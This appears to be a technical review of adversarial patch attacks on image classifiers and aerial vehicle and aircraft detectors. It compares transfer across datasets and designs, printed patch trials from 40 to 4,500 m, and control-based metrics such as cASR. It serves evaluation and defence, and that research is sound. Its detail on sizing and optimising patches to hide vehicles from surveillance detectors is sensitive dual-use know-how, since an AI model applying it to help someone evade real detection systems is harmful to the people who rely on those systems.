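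The study's summary reports fooling rates of up to about 99%. In those tests, the fixed classifier had been trained on ImageNet, so only the generator's training pictures came from another domain. For example, a generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 on 99.0% of photographs and the more distant ResNet-152 on 47.9%.

A stricter test used a surrogate trained only to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The budget in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

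| Alteration | Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 10 | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on comics | 10 | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 32 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 32 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator trained on comics | 32 | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

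Every generator changed more labels than random noise did, so the attacks transferred to some extent. But when the surrogate and the generator's images were both medical, the gain over noise at the smaller budget was only about 4 points on ResNet-50 and 3 on DenseNet-121. The 88% in the study's conclusion is for VGG-19 at the larger budget, where noise alone changed 61% of the labels.

DenseNet-121 was the hardest target to fool even though the X-ray surrogate has the same design, which suggests that a shared design is not enough for an attack to transfer. VGG-19, which has a different design, was the most sensitive to both the attacks and plain noise. This agrees with the part of the gradient formula that depends only on the target.

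*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) varied the source of the data, the design of the model and the balance of the classes. The team set three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women) and collected 10,000 images for each task from Bing and another 10,000 from Google. For every task and source, they trained three model designs at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which made 72 classifiers. Each of the three conditions could match or differ between surrogate and target, giving eight cases. The study used seven optimised attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring or adding a black square, and produced about 13,000 results.

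A difference in design between surrogate and target reduced the attacks' success the most, often to almost nothing. Success was higher in all four cases where the two models shared a design, including the two where their images came from different search engines. Photographs from Bing and Google are much more alike than photographs and X-rays, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the X-ray one. The study also fine-tuned standard networks, so two models of the same design had probably started from the same pretrained weights, and some of the advantage of a shared design may come from that shared earlier training.

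Class balance also affected whether attacks succeeded. When a class made up only 20% of the target model's training images, attacks that made the model mistake that class for the other always succeeded, while attacks in the opposite direction were very hard. A detector trained on many cars and few trucks might similarly be easier to fool into mistaking trucks for cars, though nobody has shown this with patches on overhead images.

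The separate test of data source does not fully support its conclusion. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks made with Bing-trained models against Google-trained ones with attacks in the other direction. The surrogate and target have different data sources in both directions, so the comparison can't show how much that difference reduces attack success. In the task of classifying men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models succeeded more often, but those models were also less accurate on clean images. For cats and dogs, the study reports a statistically significant difference but describes the two curves as almost overlapping.

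The simple edits did better than an optimised attack in 24% to 30% of paired comparisons, depending on the task, mostly where the designs differed. An attack that largely fails to transfer may have no more effect than a black square.

These percentages are hard to compare because the attacks changed the pictures by different amounts. Naseer and colleagues capped the change to any one pixel at 10 to 32 levels out of 255. Alecci and colleagues searched up to 0.3 of the full range, or about 77 levels, and accepted pictures with an average similarity score as low as 0.4, where 1 means identical. Demontis and colleagues limited the total length of the change to 5 over 784 pixels, or about 46 levels per pixel if spread evenly. A patch has no such limit, but it changes only part of the picture.

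Tests on commercial systems better reflect an outside attacker's position, because the attacker doesn't know the target's data, design or training. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google using 180 combinations of surrogate model, dataset and attack method. The attacks performed poorly on average, though every kind succeeded at a rate clearly above zero.

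Several laboratory findings did not hold for these services. Demontis and colleagues had found that attacks built on simpler surrogates transfer better, but Mao and colleagues found no consistent relation between transfer and a surrogate's number of layers, and no surrogate design was best against every service. An evaluator should test with several surrogates, because the failure of an attack built on one is weak evidence that attacks built on others would fail.

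### Patches on overhead images

In 2020, Ajaya Adhikari, Richard den Hollander and colleagues published an early digital patch for hiding aircraft. According to *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022), they adapted code for hiding people from surveillance cameras and made the patches on DOTA images. Van Etten considers the patches potentially quite effective, but notes that they were tested on a single class and on images with little variety in object size and viewing angle.

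Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, tested transfer between three datasets, DOTA, NWPU VHR-10 (800 images in ten classes) and RSOD (976 images in four classes). For each dataset, they optimised one patch to lower the objectness score of a YOLOv3 detector trained on that dataset, then pasted the patch onto every aircraft, resizing it to suit each one. They also tried all three patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors.

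The table shows the drop in average precision for aircraft, grouped by the dataset used to train and test the target detector. All the patches were made using YOLOv3, so the results are white-box only where a YOLOv3 detector is tested with the patch from its own dataset.

| Target dataset | Target detector | Clean score | Fall with DOTA patch | Fall with NWPU patch | Fall with RSOD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
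| DOTA | YOLOv3 | 0.931 | 0.482 (white-box) | 0.300 | 0.340 |
| DOTA | YOLOv5 | 0.972 | 0.235 | 0.127 | 0.160 |
| DOTA | Faster R-CNN | 0.815 | 0.205 | 0.139 | 0.206 |
| NWPU | YOLOv3 | 0.881 | 0.145 | 0.239 (white-box) | 0.119 |
| NWPU | YOLOv5 | 0.906 | 0.227 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| NWPU | Faster R-CNN | 0.709 | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| RSOD | YOLOv3 | 0.920 | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.202 (white-box) |
| RSOD | YOLOv5 | 0.920–0.928 | 0.155 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
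| RSOD | Faster R-CNN | 0.720 | 0.212 | 0.199 | 0.214 |

Against YOLOv3, a patch from another dataset lowered the score by 50% to 77% as much as the dataset's own patch did. Lu and colleagues interpret this as strong transfer between datasets. But they tested no random or plain patch, and covering part of an aircraft lowers the score whatever the pattern. If a grey square of the same size had lowered the NWPU detector's score by 0.10, the pattern of its own patch would account for a further drop of 0.139, and the pattern of the RSOD patch for only 0.019. The share carried over would then be 14% instead of 50%.

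Other entries in the table make a large covering effect plausible. For Faster R-CNN, the dataset a patch came from hardly mattered. In five of six comparisons, the drops in score caused by a patch from another dataset and a patch from the same dataset differed by at most 0.015. On RSOD, the YOLOv3 patch also harmed YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN slightly more than the YOLOv3 detector it was made for. Both patterns would appear if most of the damage came from covering the aircraft, but also if the patches exploited some feature common to all the detectors. Only a control patch could separate the two explanations.

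DOTA shows most clearly that a patch's effect can depend on its pattern. DOTA's own patch lowered YOLOv3's accuracy by 0.482, compared with 0.300 and 0.340 for the other two patches. It lowered the other detectors' accuracy by less than half as much. The white-box effect was evidently specific in part to the data and in part to the detector's design.

Lu and colleagues also conclude that patches transfer better between similar designs, but their evidence is weak. They rely on YOLOv5 losing more on average than Faster R-CNN (0.238 against 0.190, with patches from the same dataset), although YOLOv5 started with higher clean scores. As a share of the clean score, Faster R-CNN lost slightly more than YOLOv5 on DOTA and clearly more on RSOD.

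The change of domain in this study was fairly mild. DOTA and NWPU both contain Google Earth images, and resizing the patch in proportion to each aircraft removed any mismatch of scale. Such a mismatch may be why the patches failed in the desert test. A physical patch has a fixed size, whereas a digital patch set to a quarter of the aircraft's length would be 10 m wide on a 40 m airliner and 3 m wide on a 12 m light aircraft. The test images also came from the datasets' training sets, which probably raised the clean scores.

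Van Etten used a more varied dataset, VisDrone, which has drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. The detector he trained on it reached a mean F1 of 0.55 for cars, vans, trucks and buses. He made 24 patches of different sizes, colours and degrees of transparency, which lowered the mean F1 to between 0.25 and 0.49, with an average of 0.38. Larger and more opaque patches worked better, as would be expected if the patches worked partly by covering the vehicle, and this study has no control patch either. He tested the patches on new images, but always with the same detector and dataset, so the result is evidence only for the mildest kind of transfer.

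His other experiment tested how well a defence transfers. He trained a detector to find the patches themselves, using ten of the 24. It averaged an F1 of 0.75 on those ten and 0.73 on twelve of the other 14. On the last two, both black-and-white, it scored 0.13 and 0.12. A patch detector can also fail on patches unlike those it was trained on, so an evaluator should test it on such patches.

None of these overhead studies included a transformer-based or open-vocabulary detector, so their figures may not hold for newer models.

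### Changing one thing at a time

A useful transfer test starts from a case where the patch is known to work, then changes the test images, the training data and the detector design separately. In the layout below, the evaluator makes a patch using a YOLO detector trained on xView and wants to know whether it also works against a Faster R-CNN trained on DOTA.

| Step | Target's training data | Target's design | Test images | What a weaker effect suggests |
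|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | xView | YOLO | xView | The patch was poor from the start |
| New random start | xView | YOLO | xView | Ordinary variation between training runs |
| New test images | xView | YOLO | DOTA | The patch depends on scale, sharpness or surroundings |
| New training data | DOTA | YOLO | xView | The two detectors learned different fragile features |
| New design | xView | Faster R-CNN | xView | The patch depends on the design |
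| Everything new | DOTA | Faster R-CNN | DOTA | Compare with the separate losses |

No test image may have been used to train the detectors or the patch, and scores should cover only classes that both datasets label. The "new random start" row follows from the work of Katzir and Elovici. If retraining the same detector on the same data already halves the patch's effect, retraining alone could explain a similar loss after a change of dataset. The last row is necessary because the combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses.

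Lu and colleagues' comparison between datasets corresponds to changing two rows at once, because each target detector was tested on images from its own training dataset. An evaluator can separate the two changes by testing both detectors on both sets of images, which gives four combinations.

Each row needs four scores on the same images: with no patch, with a control patch, with the transferred patch, and with a native patch made for that target and those images. The native patch shows how vulnerable the target is to begin with. It has the same purpose as the reference detector in the comparison of clean accuracy. The evaluator can then compute:

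share carried over = (control score − transferred score) / (control score − native score)

Suppose the average precision is 0.80 with no patch, 0.70 with the control, 0.55 with the transferred patch and 0.30 with the native one. Compared with the control, the transferred patch's pattern lowers precision by 0.15 and the native patch's by 0.40, so 0.15 / 0.40, or 38%, of the effect carried over. Without the control, the figure would be 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%. When the native patch lowers precision only slightly more than the control does, the ratio becomes unstable, and the two differences are more informative. The ratio also doesn't correct for a target detector that misses most objects on clean images, which a later section discusses.

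Within the "new test images" row, the evaluator should test scale separately, first running the patch on xView images resized to DOTA's resolution and then on real DOTA images. If the patch stops working on the resized xView images, new scenery isn't the cause. The evaluator must also choose whether to keep the patch's size fixed in pixels, in metres or relative to the object. Only a fixed size in metres corresponds to something a person could lay on the ground.

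Shared pretraining can undermine the test in the "new training data" row. If both detectors started from the same COCO weights, as Hartnett and colleagues' four did, they may still share some features learned from COCO even when their later training data differ. Training one more target detector from different initial weights would show how much this matters.

The test takes a moderate amount of computing time. Two datasets, two designs and three random starts make 12 detectors. Hartnett and colleagues needed one to eight hours per detector, and at that rate all 12 would take 12 to 96 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to make the patches. Because transfer varies so much between images, the evaluator should also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenes rather than overlapping tiles.

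An evaluator who has both models can also measure the cosine between their gradients over the patch area without running an attack. Demontis and colleagues point out that this gives only relative transfer, since the damage also depends on the length of the target's gradient. Comparing the cosine and the gradient length across the rows would show whether a patch weakened because the models' gradients point in different directions or because the target is less sensitive.

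Finally, the evaluator should count missed objects, wrong classes and false boxes separately in every row, because a patch can keep one effect and lose another on new images, as the xView patch did in the desert study.

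## Testing printed patches from the air

The digital tests so far did not include the changes that printing and filming make to a patch. Even if an attacker optimises a patch on pictures of a street and lays it in that same street, the filmed pattern differs from the one in the image file.

### What printing, distance and light change

Printers can't reproduce every colour in an image file. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on a standard scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1. Printing reduced the average intensity of the colours by 46%.

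This loss doesn't necessarily protect a model. In a simulated city, the team compared a pattern limited to colours the printer had produced with one drawn from an idealised palette. The printable pattern did more harm to three segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, but less to two object detectors.

Distance removes fine detail. If a pattern has R cells along a side of s metres, and the GSD is g, then:

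cells per image pixel = R g / s

Shrestha and colleagues used a pattern 256 cells wide on a decal 2 m wide. At a height of 40 m, their simulated camera has a GSD of 0.056 m, so the decal is 36 pixels wide. Each pixel is about 7 cells wide and averages roughly 50 cells. At 80 m, the decal is 18 pixels wide and each pixel averages about 200 cells.

Light changes the printed pattern's brightness and contrast, and the camera's automatic exposure adjusts the whole frame. Weather also affects the detector when no patch is present. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to images of a street, and a car detector's clean mAP fell from 0.562 to 0.342. An outdoor test therefore needs patch-free footage from the same conditions, or the evaluator may blame the patch for a loss that the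 weather caused.

### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 m

Du and colleagues released their study of printed car patches as a preprint in 2021 and presented it at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2022. They attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on COCO and then fine-tuned on 20,306 COWC images. The detector scored an mAP of 0.50 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on other COWC images.

Du and colleagues first photographed the two places they planned to attack: a side street, from the tenth floor of a building 40 m up, and a car park, from a drone at 60 m. They then optimised separate patches for each place, using 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park. The attack was white-box, which they describe as the worst case for the defender.

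The detector already worked in both places, giving unpatched cars objectness scores above 0.9 in the published examples. For the digital test, the team used the detector's own boxes as labels, after removing false ones by hand. The labels therefore left out any cars the detector missed on clean images, and its overall clean accuracy in the two places is unknown.

The patches were meant to lower the detector's objectness scores so that it would miss the cars. One design was a single sheet on the car's roof, measuring 1.19 by 0.84 m. The other used three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide, so the attacker didn't have to touch the car. During optimisation, the team pasted each patch into the images at about its real size and randomly varied its size, angle, brightness and contrast.

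The first test of the patches was digital and measured the average share of a car's objectness score that each patch removed. For example, a patch that lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.27 removes a share of 0.70. The controls were random patterns.

| Place and position of the patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 0.290 | 0.712 | 0.422 |
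| Side street, around the car | 0.220 | 0.814 | 0.594 |
| Car park, on the roof | 0.513 | 0.878 | 0.365 |

The optimised patches were clearly more effective than the random ones, but the random ones also had a large effect. In the car park, a random pattern had 58% of the optimised patch's effect. The car park patch has the highest total in the table, but optimising its pattern added the least. The cars there were parked too close together to test the strips.

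### Results with the printed patches

The team printed the optimised patches on coated paper, placed them on or around three cars and filmed the cars at 25 frames per second. They summarised the footage with the objectness score ratio (OSR):

OSR = mean objectness of the car with the patch / mean objectness of the same car without it

An OSR of 1 means the patch had no effect on the score, and lower values mean a stronger attack. In the table, "sun" and "shade" refer to parked cars, while the moving cars drove through both sun and shade.

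| Place | Car | Roof, sun | Roof, shade | Roof, moving | Around the car, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Side street | White | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| Car park | White | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Car park | Blue | – | 0.208 | – | – |

The ratios run from 0.197 to 0.748, which means that the patches lowered the scores by between 80% and 25%. (Du and colleagues give the largest reduction as 85%, which doesn't match their table.)

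Two of the digital rankings reversed. The strips around the car had beaten the roof patch digitally, but the roof patch did better on both cars when the team filmed them parked in the sun. There are two proposed explanations, neither of which has been tested. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, whereas small placement errors or changes in viewpoint disrupt a pattern around it. The strips are also only 0.2 m wide, so they blur into the road sooner. At COWC's GSD of 0.15 m, a strip would be little more than one pixel wide.

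The car park patch reduced objectness more than the street's roof patch in digital tests, but when printed it did worse on both the grey and the white car in the sun. The greater height at the car park may be the reason, though the two places also had different patches, cameras and backgrounds.

The physical test had no printed control, which makes the weaker results hard to interpret. In the digital car park test, a random pattern left about 0.49 of the objectness. Two of the three printed car park patches left more than that (0.509 and 0.746), so a random print might have done as much. The street evidence is stronger, because all six printed roof results were between 0.197 and 0.343, while a random roof patch left about 0.71 in the digital test. The digital and physical measures average the scores differently, so comparisons between them are only rough.

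A patch can also lower the score without hiding the car. If the car's objectness is 0.91 without a patch, an OSR of 0.285 lowers the average to 0.26, well below the detector's cut-off of 0.5. With an OSR of 0.746 the average is 0.68, and the detector would probably still report the car in most frames. Because an average can mask large swings between frames, Du and colleagues also plot a normalised detection rate, which is the share of frames in which the score passes a cut-off with the patch, divided by the same share without it.

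The 4,699 patched frames from the side street amount to about three minutes of video and show only two cars, so the test was smaller than the frame count suggests. The study shows that printed patches can strongly affect an overhead detector under favourable conditions, but it covered only three cars in two places, too few to show how often they would do so.

### A digital rerun without a new physical test

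Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of the earlier study with the same detector design, training dataset, heights and patch sizes, and got similar results. The roof patch removed 73% of the objectness, compared with 71% in the earlier study, and the strips around the car removed 86%, compared with 81%. They also tested strips on only two sides of the car, which removed 67%.

Woo and Lee's physical results come from the same experiment as those of Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee describe the filming as their own, but the caption of their results table cites Du and colleagues, and all 11 ratios match the earlier study to three decimal places. Their frame counts, 5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park, also equal the earlier study's totals (4,699 + 526 and 1,084 + 1,042). Shrestha and colleagues already cite Woo and Lee as separate support for their own physical result, so the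 same measurements could easily be counted twice.

The rerun's most useful addition is mAP, which the original study reports only in a supplement. These scores are for digital patches on the side street:

| Position of the patch | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Share of the loss that a random pattern also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 0.562 | 0.200 | 0.060 | 72% |
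| Around the car | 0.562 | 0.273 | 0.075 | 59% |
| On two sides | 0.562 | 0.397 | 0.109 | 37% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns caused most of the loss. Measured by mAP, this is true only for the strips on two sides. A random roof patch lowered mAP by 0.362, compared with 0.502 for the optimised roof patch. Measured by objectness, the same random patch had only 40% of the optimised patch's effect. The two measures may differ because mAP also falls when the detector draws false boxes on the pattern or misplaces the box around a car, whereas the objectness measure uses only the highest-scoring box on each car.

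Objectness and mAP also give different rankings for the patches that the team made with simulated weather. In all six comparisons, these patches reduced objectness less than the ordinary ones did, but mAP fell further with them. An evaluator should report both measures, each with a control, before ranking attacks.

### Why one outdoor test succeeded and the other failed

The result seems to contradict the desert test by Hartnett and colleagues, in which printed patches on a Jeep had almost no effect, but the two tests differ in nearly every way that could affect the outcome.

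| | Desert test | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the scene used to make the patches | None | 780 of the street, 500 of the car park |
| Detector's performance there without patches | Three of four detectors boxed the Jeep in most frames, but one misnamed it | Found the tested cars with high scores |
| Height | Mostly 122 m | 40 and 60 m |
| Printed scale | 1.2 m wide, though the digital xView patch corresponded to 48 m | 1.19 m sheet or 3.2 m strips, pasted digitally at about real size |
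| Random transformations during optimisation | None for seven patches, resizing for one | Size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise |
| Goal of the attack | Raise the detector's total error | Lower objectness so that cars disappear |
| Number of classes | 1, 4, 60 or 80 | 1 |
| Detector design | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |

The patches were made for the scenes where the team later filmed them, so the background, viewing angle and typical size of a car were all close to those used in the optimisation. This match between domains could explain the success, but each of the other differences also favoured this attack. A lower flight and random transformations should both help a printed patch to survive filming. The goal was also narrower, because the patch only had to lower a one-class detector's confidence in "car" for the car to go undetected.

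In the desert tests, the printed patches failed even against the detector trained on very similar footage, while a patch pasted digitally into a desert frame worked. These results also suggest that domain match doesn't fully explain the failures. The mismatch between the patch's optimised and printed sizes seems at least as likely a cause.

Du and colleagues could have tested the effect of domain more directly by filming the street patch in the car park and the car park patch in the street, keeping the detector, goal and random transformations the same. They don't report such a test, so the study provides no evidence about whether a printed patch made for one place works in another. Filming each patch from both heights at both places would also separate the effect of place from that of distance.

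### An attack tested from 1,000 to 4,500 m

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) tested a single attack over a wide range of distances, but with a digital pattern and a roughly side-on view of the vehicles. The researchers, from the Dutch research institute TNO, used existing video of nine vehicle types driving in circles 1,000 to 5,000 m away, leaving out the farthest footage. They overlaid a faint pattern on the whole frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255.

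They optimised the pattern on daytime infrared images taken at 1,500 m, then tested it at seven other distances against the same YOLOv3 detector.

| Distance | mAP without the pattern | mAP with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 |

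The mean mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07, and the average reduction was 88.6%. The summary gives a median reduction above 95%, but the median across the seven distances is about 90%. Random noise of the same strength left the mean at 0.55, and shuffling the pattern's pixels left it at 0.46. Most of the damage therefore came from the arrangement of the pixels.

This result shows that one pattern can hide objects of many sizes when the attacker controls the image file, but not that a printed patch would work at such distances. The overlay covers the same pixels whether the vehicle is near or far. A printed patch would shrink in the image along with the vehicle, becoming 4.5 times narrower between 1,000 and 4,500 m, and printing and the atmosphere would also alter its appearance.

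The attack transferred poorly between sensors. Van Lier and colleagues trained separate detectors for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light, and made a pattern for each using only two vehicle types. On the other seven types, the daytime infrared pattern lowered mAP by 97% on its own detector and images, but by 39% at night and 29% in visible light. The visible-light pattern lowered it by 75% on its own images, but by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. The tests across sensors changed both the detector and the images, so it is unclear which mattered more.

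### Model aircraft and model cars

Scale models are a cheaper way to test printed patches. An object of length L at distance d appears f L / d pixels long, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so a model 50 times smaller than the object appears the same size from 50 times closer. But a model test leaves out most of the air between the camera and the target, and the printer's dots are larger relative to the smaller patch. The models may also reflect light differently from real vehicles.

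Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested aircraft patches in two partly physical ways. First they photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in images from an existing dataset. The first test includes the effects of ink and a camera, but not the effects of distance and sunlight on a patch lying on an aircraft. Then they put patches on model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances.

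The team reports that the patches worked on most targets, and that the predicted probability of some aircraft fell from nearly 1 to 0. But they show the physical results mainly as example pictures, without success rates or printed controls. A patch can look very effective in one frame but do little in general. In simulated images, patches that Shrestha and colleagues fitted to individual frames removed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch from a segmentation model's output. A single patch designed to work on many vehicles and views removed only 6.5% on the same frames.

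In their digital tests, Lian and colleagues used random noise as a control only for patches on the aircraft. They considered it unnecessary for patches beside the aircraft, since these don't cover any of it. The car results contradict this reasoning. Random strips around a car lowered mAP from 0.562 to 0.273, so a new object next to a target can evidently affect a detector without covering any of the target.

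*Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) describes photographs of a model car with a 2 cm patch on its roof, taken to simulate the view from a drone at 30 to 60 m. On grass, the detector's mAP was 0.274 with the study's patch and 0.308 with one made by an earlier method. The study's patch had been less effective in digital tests, so the ranking reversed here too. The study attributes the reversal to its patch's colours, which matched the grass. However, the difference is only 0.034 and comes from one detector.

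Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal from the same position. None of the attacks succeeded, and they calculate that the true success rate is probably no higher than 0.133. At the usual 95% confidence level, that bound corresponds to about 21 attempts. Their simulations had predicted a success rate of 0.121, and at that rate 21 attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both the simulated rate and a complete failure of the printed attack. It is also weak evidence about object detectors in particular, because even in simulation the optimised decals raised the failure rate of the four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over a plain design of the same size.

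*EVD4UAV* (2024) is a dataset of 6,284 drone images made for studying patch attacks. The images are labeled by altitude and show vehicle roofs clearly. Before paying for a flight, an evaluator could use them to find the height at which a digital patch stops working, but would still need to check the result with a printed patch.

A limited search found no newer independent test of printed patches on full-size vehicles filmed outdoors. Woo and Lee cite two studies that might qualify. Chen and others (2024) studied how patches change between screen and print, and Li and others (2025) studied patches placed in the background. Woo and Lee describe both too briefly to establish whether either team filmed full-size vehicles from the air.

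## Measuring vulnerability fairly when clean accuracy has dropped

A detector that finds fewer objects in new imagery may also be easier to attack there. Tests on image classifiers suggest that it usually is, if the attacker computes the attack afresh on the new images. A patch prepared on the old images can do either more or less harm on the new ones, depending on the model. The most common measures of attack strength can't reliably show these differences, because they mix the effect of the attack with the accuracy the model had already lost.

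### How the starting score distorts the result

A floor effect occurs when a score starts so close to its minimum that it has little room to fall. The xView detector in the desert study had a clean mAP of 0.05, so no attack could have lowered it by more than 0.05. In general, the drop in mAP shrinks as the detector's clean accuracy falls, even if the attack works just as well on the objects the detector still finds.

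The raw attack success rate is the share of all patched objects that the detector misses. It errs in the opposite direction because it includes objects that the detector would have missed anyway. The invented example below has 1,000 vehicles in each place and assumes that the adversarial patch never helps the detector find a vehicle that it missed with a plain patch.

| | Familiar place | New place |
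|---|---|---|
| Found with no patch | 900 | 300 |
| Found with a plain patch | 850 | 250 |
| Found with the adversarial patch | 340 | 100 |
| Drop in recall from no patch to adversarial patch | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Raw attack success rate | 66% | 90% |
| Share of vehicles found with the plain patch that the adversarial patch hides | 60% | 60% |

In both places, the patch's pattern hides 60% of the vehicles that the detector can find when something plain covers the same area. The drop in recall makes the patch look much weaker in the new place, while the raw success rate makes it look much stronger.

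Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) recorded a floor effect with image classifiers in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained each classifier on several source domains and tested it on an unseen one. Their attack changed each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255. Some classifiers had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The last column below is the points lost divided by the clean accuracy.

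| Classifier | Domain | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap animals, ordinary training | Source | 86.7% | 0.0% | 86.7 | 100% |
| | Unseen | 44.1% | 0.0% | 44.1 | 100% |
| Camera-trap animals, adversarial training | Source | 71.6% | 52.9% | 18.8 | 26% |
| | Unseen | 27.5% | 4.0% | 23.6 | 86% |
| Everyday objects, adversarial training | Source | 72.0% | 52.3% | 19.7 | 27% |
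| | Unseen | 52.2% | 34.0% | 18.2 | 35% |

The attack overturned all of the ordinary camera-trap classifier's correct predictions in both domains, but accuracy fell by only half as many percentage points in the unseen domain. For the everyday-object classifier, the drop in points was slightly smaller in the unseen domain, while the share of correct predictions lost rose from 27% to 35%. Judged by points alone, this classifier would seem slightly safer in the unseen domain.

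Dividing by the clean score is enough for attacks this faint, since they don't cover anything. The objectness score ratio that Du and colleagues used for printed patches also divides by the clean score, but a patch covers part of the object, so the ratio counts the effect of covering it as part of the attack.

### Conditional attack success rate and its control patch

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure that deals with both problems, the conditional attack success rate (cASR). The evaluator first runs the model on every image with a plain grey control patch on the object. The images on which the model still finds the object form the control set, G. The evaluator then replaces the grey patch with the adversarial one, at the same size and position, and counts how many images in G the model now gets wrong:

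cASR = (images in G that the model gets wrong with the adversarial patch) / (images in G)

Here, a model "finds" an object if one of its boxes overlaps the labelled box with an IoU of at least 0.5. G excludes any object that the model misses under the grey patch, whether the miss is due to the new domain or to the patch covering part of the object.

Earlier studies included parts of this method. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) compared its patches with a grey one to rule out covering the object as the cause of missed detections. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) called for a score that accounts for baseline performance, because a detector often reported bottles in its test scenes even without a patch. The success rate in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) leaves out images in which the detector already finds no person.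 This removes many ordinary misses, but the rate still counts a hidden object as a success for the attacker even if any plain patch would have hidden it.

The choice of control matters because a grey square shows the effect of covering an object but not the effect of a busy texture. A grey sheet on the car roofs might have lowered mAP less than Woo and Lee's random patterns did. An evaluator can build one control set with grey squares and another with random patterns, then check whether the cASR changes. For a detector with many classes, the rule for "finds" also has to state whether the class must be right. If the class can be wrong, a Jeep that changes from "small car" to "haul truck" under the patch counts as a survivor.

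cASR also ignores false boxes. The small OATML patch in the desert study, which added false boxes but hid almost no Humvees, would have had a cASR close to zero. For attacks that add boxes, *APRICOT* (2019) offers a complementary count. It credits the attack only with detections that overlap the patch by an IoU of at least 0.10, which leaves out most of the detector's ordinary errors elsewhere in the picture. The evaluator still needs a control patch to learn how many boxes a harmless pattern attracts.

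### Eleven models moved from photographs to street scenes

Liang, Luo and Yuan used cASR to compare three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five vision-language models. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in text, which can include box coordinates. The five tested were small enough to run on a device such as a robot, with at most about 3 billion parameters.

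The team made one patch for each model, with full knowledge of that model. They optimised the patches on 1,324 images from COCO, PASCAL VOC and AdvT-Shirt, a set of photographs of people in shirts with adversarial patterns designed against older detectors. Every image showed exactly one person. The patch was a square half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, pasted over the middle of the body, and the team varied its angle and brightness at random during optimisation. They then tested each patch on 331 other images from the same three sources and on 999 daytime street scenes from Waymo, filmed from a moving vehicle.

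Without a patch, the models found 83% to 100% of the people in each of the three original sources. All the models did worse on Waymo. In the table, "wrong box" means the model drew a box but not on the person. The rest of each cASR figure comes from images where the model drew no box.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy, Waymo | cASR, original sources | cASR, Waymo | Wrong box, original sources | Wrong box, Waymo |
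|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 74.5% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 75.5% | 65.3% | 38.7% | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 65.8% | 61.9% | 80.4% | 8.4% | 19.2% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 75.2% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 89.8% | 63.6% | 62.1% | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open-vocabulary | 90.7% | 54.9% | 40.2% | 25.0% | 38.9% |
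| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 51.1% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
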